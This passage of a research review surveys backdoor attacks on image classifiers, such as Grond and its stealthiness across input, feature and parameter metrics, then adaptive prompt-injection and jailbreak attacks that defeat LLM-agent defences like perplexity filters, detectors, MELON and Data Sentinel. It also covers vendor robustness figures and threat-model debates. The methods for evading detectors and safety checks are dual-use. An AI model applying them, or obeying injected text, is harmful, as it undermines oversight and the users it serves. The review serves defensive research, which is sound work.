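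The detectors also did badly against Grond. Among 20 Grond models trained at a 5% poisoning rate, Neural Cleanse flagged five and FeatureRE flagged none. At a 0.5% rate, Neural Cleanse flagged one of 20. The input detector IBD-PSC caught every BadNets trigger with 8% false alarms, but it caught no Grond triggers and had 10% false alarms.

Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive defence that used the actual trigger to compute TAC and pruned the channels with the highest values. For ten of the older attacks, pruning at some cutoff removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. For Grond, it damaged clean accuracy because the backdoor was harder to separate from normal behaviour. An ordinary defender would not know the trigger, so this is a demanding test of how well Grond's backdoor is hidden in the weights.

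The comparison still favours the attacker because Grond's designers knew about the repairs, which were developed without knowledge of Grond. The two adaptive defences, TAC pruning and adding noise to the weights, came from Grond's own designers.

Grond also failed in some tests. On DenseNet121, another convolutional network, FT-SAM reduced its success rate to 24% or 17%, depending on which network had produced the trigger. On a small InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM reduced it to 2% when the trigger came from ResNet18, but only to 90% when the trigger came from the same architecture as the model. An attacker who supplies the model can use the same architecture for both, but that didn't help on DenseNet121.

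A defender who controls training can use CT, a method that trains a network on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels disrupt normal recognition but leave the link between trigger and target intact, so if the network still predicts an image's given label, that image is probably poisoned. When 5% of the data was poisoned, CT found 2,499 of 2,500 Grond images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. In Grond's intended setting the attacker does the training, so the recipient of the model couldn't use CT.

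### Ten attacks measured in all three spaces

Xu and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in all three spaces. The measurement study by Tajalli and colleagues, which shares two authors with the Grond paper, tests that description with a wider set of metrics. It covers ten attacks on four image datasets and three architectures. The main comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, and the other two architectures serve as partial checks. TAC and the Lipschitz bound are defined for convolutional channels, so the study has no parameter measurements for its third architecture, a vision transformer.

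They ranked the models within each dataset on every metric and averaged the ranks for each space. In the table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
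| Adap-Patch | data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest average footprint in the input space, Adap-Patch in the feature space and Grond in the parameter space. No attack or family of attacks ranks near the bottom for footprint size in all three. Grond comes closest, as the only attack that ranks below the middle in every space.

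These ranks compare attacks with each other, not with a detector's threshold, so a model in the middle of the ranking might be easy or practically impossible to detect. The table shows that other attacks leave smaller traces than Grond in the input and feature spaces, but not whether Grond would pass a given inspection.

The scoring also treats a lower Lipschitz bound as stealthier, even when it is below that of a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the highest bound was 6.1 in the clean ResNet18 and 3.6 in the Grond model with 5% poison. A detector that also checked for unusually low bounds might pick up this difference, although on Tiny-ImageNet the two values were nearly the same.

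### Is Grond's trigger imperceptible?

Tajalli and colleagues rate the input footprint of clean-label attacks, the family that includes Grond, as high. This appears to contradict the 2025 paper, which calls Grond's trigger imperceptible. But the only other member of the family is Narcissus, which probably accounts for most of the rating, with an input score of 0.89 compared with Grond's 0.42. Narcissus uses a much stronger trigger during the attack than during training, with L2 distances of 10.0 and 3.4 on CIFAR-10, and the rating reflects both.

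The two studies also use different standards. Xu and colleagues base their claim on the small limit on how much each pixel can change, and show example images with no visible difference. Tajalli and colleagues also use metrics that add up changes across the image. Grond changes nearly every pixel a little, so its total change on CIFAR-10 (the L1 distance) is 88, compared with 13 for the BadNets patch. But the patch changes some pixels more than 20 times as much as Grond does, so a person would find it far more easily despite its smaller L1 distance.

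Other input metrics are meant to approximate human perception, for example by comparing local structure or the responses of a separate neural network, but none directly tests what people notice. The size of Grond's trigger also varied between datasets. Its largest pixel change was 0.067 on Tiny-ImageNet, about twice the value on CIFAR-10.

### Metrics that disagree

Tajalli and colleagues computed rank correlations between all their metrics to find out whether one footprint predicts another. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both metrics, −1 means that they rank in reverse order, and 0 means that the two rankings have no consistent relation. They scored every metric so that higher values mean larger footprints.

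| Metrics compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

In these data, a small input footprint doesn't predict a small parameter footprint. The negative value for input and parameter metrics suggests that hiding the trigger in the image makes the backdoor more conspicuous in the weights, but the interval includes zero, so the data don't establish this. The intervals are wide because the 76 models come from only ten attacks. The eight versions of BadNets, for example, aren't independent evidence, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks to compute the intervals.

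Some of the agreement within a space arises because certain metrics are calculated from others. Removing three such metrics reduced the gap between the average correlations within and across spaces from 0.50 to 0.35, but the gap's interval still excluded zero.

Two of the derived metrics are new and meant to explain disagreements. WaNet's poisoned images split into subgroups according to their original class, which affects the silhouette score because it treats all poisoned images as one group. The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) compares each subgroup P separately with the clean images B of the target class:

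$$\text{DBI} = \frac{S(B) + S(P)}{M(B, P)}$$

S is a group's average distance from its own centre, and M is the distance between the two centres. CDBI averages this over all the subgroups, and a high value means they overlap with the target class. It usually agrees with the silhouette score (the correlation is about 0.89).

The other new metric, TUP, looks for channels that both respond to the trigger and can strongly influence later layers:

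$$\text{TUP}_k = \frac{\text{TAC}_k \text{ in the backdoored model}}{\text{TAC}_k \text{ in a clean model}} \times \sigma_k$$

Dividing by the clean model's response keeps a large trigger from looking suspicious only because it changes the image a lot.

An attack can look stealthy on one metric and obvious on another. DFBA puts its backdoor into a single channel in each layer. On CIFAR-10, its highest TAC was 413, while no other attack reached 15. Yet its TUP was 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets with 5% poison. TUP is averaged over all the channels in the last convolutional layer, so one extreme channel barely changes it. A defender who checked only TUP would miss the backdoor channel that the highest TAC reveals.

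### A failed backdoor looks stealthy

An attack can have a low TAC, and so seem stealthy, because the network hasn't learned the backdoor. With 5% of the training data poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time on Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset, and had a TAC of 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, its success rate was 1% and its TAC was 0.39.

The same effect appeared in a milder form across five WaNet training runs on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The attack's success rate ranged from 64% to nearly 100%, and its TUP was lower in the two runs with a weaker backdoor.

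Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks. Requiring at least 60% success removed 15 of the 76 models, and requiring 80% removed 25. The same three attacks had the smallest footprints in their respective spaces. At the 80% cutoff, however, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one model left.

To check that these weren't lucky runs, they retrained both attacks 14 more times. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models had success rates of at least 80%. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score, and Grond a lower Lipschitz bound, than any of 28 models made with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack. But Grond's TAC values overlapped with those of the other attacks.

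In the input space, BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and still had success rates close to 100%. In the feature and parameter spaces, the smallest footprints came with lower success rates. The backdoor with the smallest feature footprint, in an Adap-Patch model on Tiny-ImageNet, worked only 42% of the time.

### Do smaller footprints help against defences?

A footprint matters in practice only if a defence can use it. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether attacks with smaller footprints did better against each of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They first subtracted the differences that the dataset and the original success rate could explain, because an attack that was weak to begin with may seem easy to remove.

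Metrics were most closely related to the results of defences that used the same kind of evidence: input metrics to trigger reconstruction, feature metrics to detectors that look for separated groups, and parameter metrics to pruning and other repairs. No metric predicted the results of all ten defences.

This gives the three-space division some practical support, because real defences seem to exploit the differences it measures. It also shows why evading one defence is weak evidence that an attack will evade another. An attack that evades all ten may still leave traces that none of them measures, although theorists have constructed backdoors that are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

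A defender cannot compute most of the study's metrics. Only the Lipschitz bound can be computed from the model alone. The others require the trigger or the list of poisoned training images, so they are useful for comparing attacks rather than detecting them.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

Many evaluations of defences cover only a small part of this range. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. The two most common test attacks, BadNets and Blend, dated from 2017, and the newest of the top five from 2021. Only nine papers reported measurements of an attack's stealthiness.

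About 58% of the defences faced some kind of adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the survey's introduction, which describes such tests as almost never done. The count records whether researchers considered an adaptive attacker, not how strong the attack was.

Reporting is also inconsistent. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave attack success rates, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave accuracy on clean inputs. Many didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Only about 5% reported running time, and papers used different names for the same metrics.

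A defence can look perfect by attack success rate alone and still ruin a network's accuracy on clean inputs, as Abad and colleagues found when they reran 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, at a 0.5% poisoning rate, a defence called AIBD reduced average attack success to zero but left the networks with 3.5% accuracy, compared with 72% to 91% for undefended networks.

Results also varied with the dataset. Metasift, which selects clean training examples, kept accuracy at about 71% on ImageNet and left attack success at 1.4% or less, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy was only about 12%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have improved some of these figures. When they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate left after the defence varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

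They recommend testing defences on attacks that are stealthy in different spaces, not just on a larger number of similar attacks. They name Grond as an example of an attack that is stealthy in every space, based on the 2025 paper. Xu and Picek co-wrote that paper, the survey and the later measurement study, so the three don't independently confirm how stealthy Grond is.

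## Do language-model defences withstand adaptive attackers?

An attacker needs access to a model's training data or weights to plant a backdoor, but a jailbreak or prompt injection only requires writing text that the model will read. Text is harder to optimise than an image because a search has to replace whole tokens (words or pieces of words). This difficulty made one simple detector look surprisingly strong in 2023.

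### Filters for improbable text

That year Zou and colleagues published a search for a string of 20 tokens that, added to a forbidden request, gets the model to answer it. The search uses the gradient to suggest replacements for single tokens, tries many of them and keeps the best. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to catch them by their perplexity:

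$$\log \text{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$$

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to token xᵢ, given the tokens before it, and |X| is the number of tokens in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each and 20 attack tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The attack string alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40, so checking a prompt in short stretches can help. Jain and colleagues tested one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in windows of ten tokens.

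The thresholds were set just high enough to let through plain harmful requests with no attack string. On five open models, at most 1% of the attack strings passed either filter. Without a filter, the strings worked up to 96% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then let the attacker add perplexity to the loss. Similar methods had defeated many image detectors, but here the search couldn't satisfy both goals. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the attack worked no better than the plain request. Shortening the string to ten tokens helped the attacker somewhat. On average, 52% of these strings worked and 32% passed the windowed filter. These are separate rates, so the share that did both could be anything from 0% to 32%.

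Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weak searches available in 2023 and left open whether better ones would be developed. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts, which they considered far too many for a filter that rejects every prompt it flags.

A better search followed within about a year. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes an attack that discards every candidate the perplexity filter would flag. The target was Llama 2 7B, which has strong safety training, and the attack's designers believed it was the first adaptive attack of its type to beat such a filter on a model like this.

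Perplexity filters detect the gibberish that one search method produces, but other attacks write fluent text. In one set of tests in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 cases. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly on one that writes readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a strict threshold blocks legitimate material.

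### Eight defences of AI agents

A perplexity filter was also one of the eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025). An indirect injection arrives in outside material rather than from the user. Such injections matter most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for instance to send mail or make payments. Three of the defences were detectors. Four changed the text the model received, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside material, and one trained the model on examples of injections it had resisted.

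When a defence used a detector, the attacker's search had to fool both the agent and the detector. It used a weighted sum of the two losses, as in the attacks on image detectors, or alternated between the two goals if the agent and the detector split text into different tokens. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of plain injections but 1% or 10% of the adapted ones, depending on which of two small open models the agent used. The perplexity filter caught 65% of the strings from the search by Zou and colleagues, but about 1% of those from a later search that favours coherent text.

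The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences. Plain injections had succeeded 56% of the time on one undefended agent and 9% on the other. The adapted attacks included an optimised string that the plain ones lacked, so these figures don't show that the defences made the second agent easier to attack. Comparing optimised strings with each other is fairer. Against the perplexity filter, strings optimised without accounting for the filter succeeded 24% of the time on one agent and 22% on the other, while strings adapted to it succeeded 76% and 61% of the time.

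The attacker had full access to the model, the detector and the prompts, and faced only one defence at a time. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much the defences interfered with normal work.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They noted that most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had typically tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

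Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of new attack, all of which followed the same loop. The attacker proposes text, scores it by how the defended system responds, and uses the most promising attempts to make new proposals. Gradient methods, like the 2023 search, replace single tokens, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them unreliable for text. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training updates its parameters according to the scores. In the search method, a language model rewrites earlier attempts from a varied pool, guided by the system's responses and scores out of ten from a second model. The fourth method was a contest for human attackers.

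For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work:

| Type | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
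| Training | StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate model flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
| Detector | PIGuard | Separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
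| Secret | MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two prompting defences, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it from that task. The attack passed this check and still got the main model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence.

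MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned in the first run. If both runs make the same tool call, that call probably came from the text the tools returned, not the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find text that affected only the first run. With a full description of the defence, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

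Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase so often that the target echoed it, which raised the score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

### What the static tests missed

The detailed AgentDojo results show how much the success of a fixed attack depends on the underlying model. The table gives attack success for one fixed attack and for the automated search of up to 800 queries. The second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

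| Defence | Tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
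| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have had a perfect result. The 1% figure for Spotlighting is low for a similar reason. It comes from a run on the MetaSecAlign model, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate by just two percentage points.

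PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. The search's successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro were also quick, taking a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard.

Fixed benchmarks also leave out whole kinds of attack. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks into 24 categories by what they target and which layer of defence they get past. Three leading benchmarks, including AgentDojo, covered at most 6 of these categories, and neither AgentDojo nor its closest counterpart shared any with the main jailbreak benchmark.

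Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differ. The attackers also had large computing budgets and plenty of feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, which a service could hide. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop some simple attacks. They left out defences that set an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, since the design of those defences would have blocked most of the chosen attacks.

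### People against automated search

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted over 500 participants. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. On a set of 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, participants succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it. The search ran only once on each scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best solved 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

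People did beat MELON in the contest, but nearly all their attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% without MELON. The low success rate matters more to an attacker who risks exposure with each attempt than to one who can keep trying for free.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. This measure is close to an evasive success rate, with the user as the detector. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

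Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the success rate depends on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

### Adaptive tests by the defences' own designers

Several designers of newer defences have tried to meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues set. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model reads it, and tests it against an attacker who knows the method and all its settings and plants two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 23.20% on another. But the paper tests every defence on the same prepared documents,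 so the attacker could not learn from the filter's decisions.

*RAISED* (2026), which introduced a method for training agents to resist injections, ran a published optimiser against its own models. For most of the models and defences, no attempt scored above zero, so the optimiser had no signal to guide its search. The paper stated that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed protection only against static attacks. Athalye and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from image attacks whose searches got stuck.

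Training a new attacker for each defence is more demanding. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train separate attackers against the defended and undefended versions of each model. For web-browsing agents, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly refines the attack for each defence and lets the attacker read the defence's explanations of its decisions.

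*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons why defences that pass static tests fail adaptive ones. First, many defences assess outside text on its own, without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task. This would explain why attackers succeed with text that looks like a harmless office procedure. Second, adversarial training usually covers too few attack strategies.

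Combining detectors might help, since an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. Munirathinam (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. Attacks designed to evade one detector, which looks for changes in writing style, cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks. The attacker had adapted them to only one detector, so this is a static test of the combination. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past several detectors together.

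*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine different sets of defences against an adaptive attacker, which made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. When the secrets are known in advance, an application can search for them in a reply, which is far easier than recognising every malicious instruction. But because the filter only checks replies, it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file.

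### Developers' own figures

AI companies now publish some prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. These results often show how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

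If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, k attempts would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^k$$

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figure for a hundred is much lower, which suggests that some cases fall quickly while others resist repeated attack. The single-attempt rate alone therefore wouldn't have predicted either how bad the risk becomes or where it levels off.

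The kind of task also matters. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports these figures for coding environments and a rate of 0% for the same model when it operated a computer with extended reasoning.

Anthropic reported considerably lower rates for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The system card's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

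| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The benchmark comes from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, who turned 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks into a benchmark. If Anthropic used this set or a successor, the table shows how well each model resists attacks that people developed against other models. This is useful because attackers reuse what works, but it is a static test. Anthropic also chose which results to publish about its competitors.

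The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Anthropic has been cautious too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% attack success rate, achieved by an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, as a meaningful risk.

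Companies measure different things, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic has reported attack success over campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 system card used a different measure. VentureBeat reports that in an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figure.

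### Stronger attackers in late 2026

Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in the Gray Swan contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this means developers have solved prompt injection.

They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated areas, such as tutoring and health records. The user's task needs only one set of tools, and the attacker tries to get the agent to use a particular tool from the other. The unwanted action is usually harmless in itself. A model that would otherwise obey outside text might refuse an obviously dangerous instruction because it recognises the danger. Harmless goals test only whether the model follows the wrong instructions.

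The attacker was a swarm of AI agents, split into teams that each started from a different strategy. The agents shared notes, and could see the best attempts so far and draw on a library of strategies that had worked before. This is the same loop as in the 2025 attacks, but with many attackers learning from each other.

With the strongest attackers, even the most resistant models still followed injected instructions in some scenarios. Every target became considerably less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, had especially low resistance despite strong results on general benchmarks. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google adds outside its Gemini models, so their results don't show how often the attack would succeed against Google's complete products.

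They also tried Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker that is both public and reproducible. It had very little success, even against the previous generation of models. Most other research groups keep their attack code private to prevent misuse. Independent designers who test a new defence with Siren may therefore get a reassuring result because the attacker is weak.

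## How much should a test assume the attacker knows?

Many of the attacks described so far relied on information that a company could try to hide, such as a detector's parameters or its confidence scores. A developer whose defence fails against such an attack may object that real attackers would know much less. This objection has some merit, but how much depends on what the test is meant to establish.

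### The case for a fully informed attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. It recommends assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, and argues that even when attackers can only send queries, it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret.

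A defence may still have something like a key, such as new random numbers drawn for each input, provided the test assumes the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed secret number added to every output does not count, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Attackers can often succeed without knowing the details a defender keeps secret. Images made to fool a substitute detector usually fooled the real one too, and hiding MELON's design would have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks on it.

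A defence that no fully informed attacker can break is also safe from anyone who knows less, because a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that full access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness.

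This reasoning applies to the best possible attack, but a tester can only run particular ones. Athalye and colleagues examined one detector against which a static attack did far better than an adaptive one. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence seems stronger against a more powerful attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. Evaluators with full access should therefore run simple attacks as well.

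### Secure or useful?

A defence is secure against a class of attackers if none of them can break it, including those who haven't tried yet. It is useful if it prevents more harm than it causes, given the attackers it actually faces. One successful attack shows that a defence isn't secure, but the defence may still be useful.

Companies often install statistical malware detectors even though they expect that a motivated attacker could fool them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, such a detector can still catch known malware used by unsophisticated attackers, or speed up analysis of malicious files by sending each one to the right expert. They also note that Carlini and Wagner, who broke ten image detectors, did not discuss whether those detectors might help against attacks already in circulation.

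Whether a defence is useful depends partly on how often attackers appear. Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks, and a defence raises accuracy on those by G but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by L. If all mistakes are equally costly, the defence is worthwhile when

$$pG > (1-p)L$$

For one adversarially trained model, Gilmer and colleagues report a break-even share of 7.1%. The model must therefore have gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary images. The 7.1% figure is for a particular 10-step attack. A stronger attack would reduce the accuracy gain, so attackers would have to be more common to justify the defence.

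### Rules that match no real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only within a small Lp distance, and wins if the model misclassifies it. Many of these papers presented the problem as a security threat, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original.

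The most common example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match have a reason to fool a copyright detector, but they don't need subtle changes, because their viewers will put up with obvious cropping or a wide border.

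Limiting how much an attacker may change an input can make a defence look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken under its own rules. They fooled it every time by changing only the background pixels, with no limit on how much. They also tried drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. This needed no access to the model, and it took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

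Some attackers can simply submit ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Against a model that is 92% accurate, it takes about 13 images on average. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

The same rules can also favour the attacker too much. A social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture, leaving them little chance to study its filter. Gilmer and colleagues say it may be unrealistic to assume that such a person knows the model and all its training data.

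Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He thought the number of errors mattered less for security than whether attackers could easily find them, repeat them and use them against many models. A method that produces errors on demand is more dangerous than an occasional misread photograph. He also regarded work on small changes as useful basic research, whether or not it had an immediate security application.

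The small-change rules also make results comparable. A defence's failure under them is informative, because an attacker who can succeed with a tiny change could also use a larger one where the situation allows it. A defence that succeeds under these rules has only been shown to resist small changes.

### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer and colleagues argued mainly from hypothetical attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence from industry. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

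They also ran the phishing study mentioned in the first section. Most of the pages for which the commercial detector gave uncertain results simply differed from everything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

Facebook's spam detector shows how little feedback an attacker may receive. Apruzzese and colleagues describe its four layers as a mixture of machine learning and other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict combines the results of several layers and doesn't arrive immediately. A spammer may not know what caused a rejection, or even that machine learning was involved.

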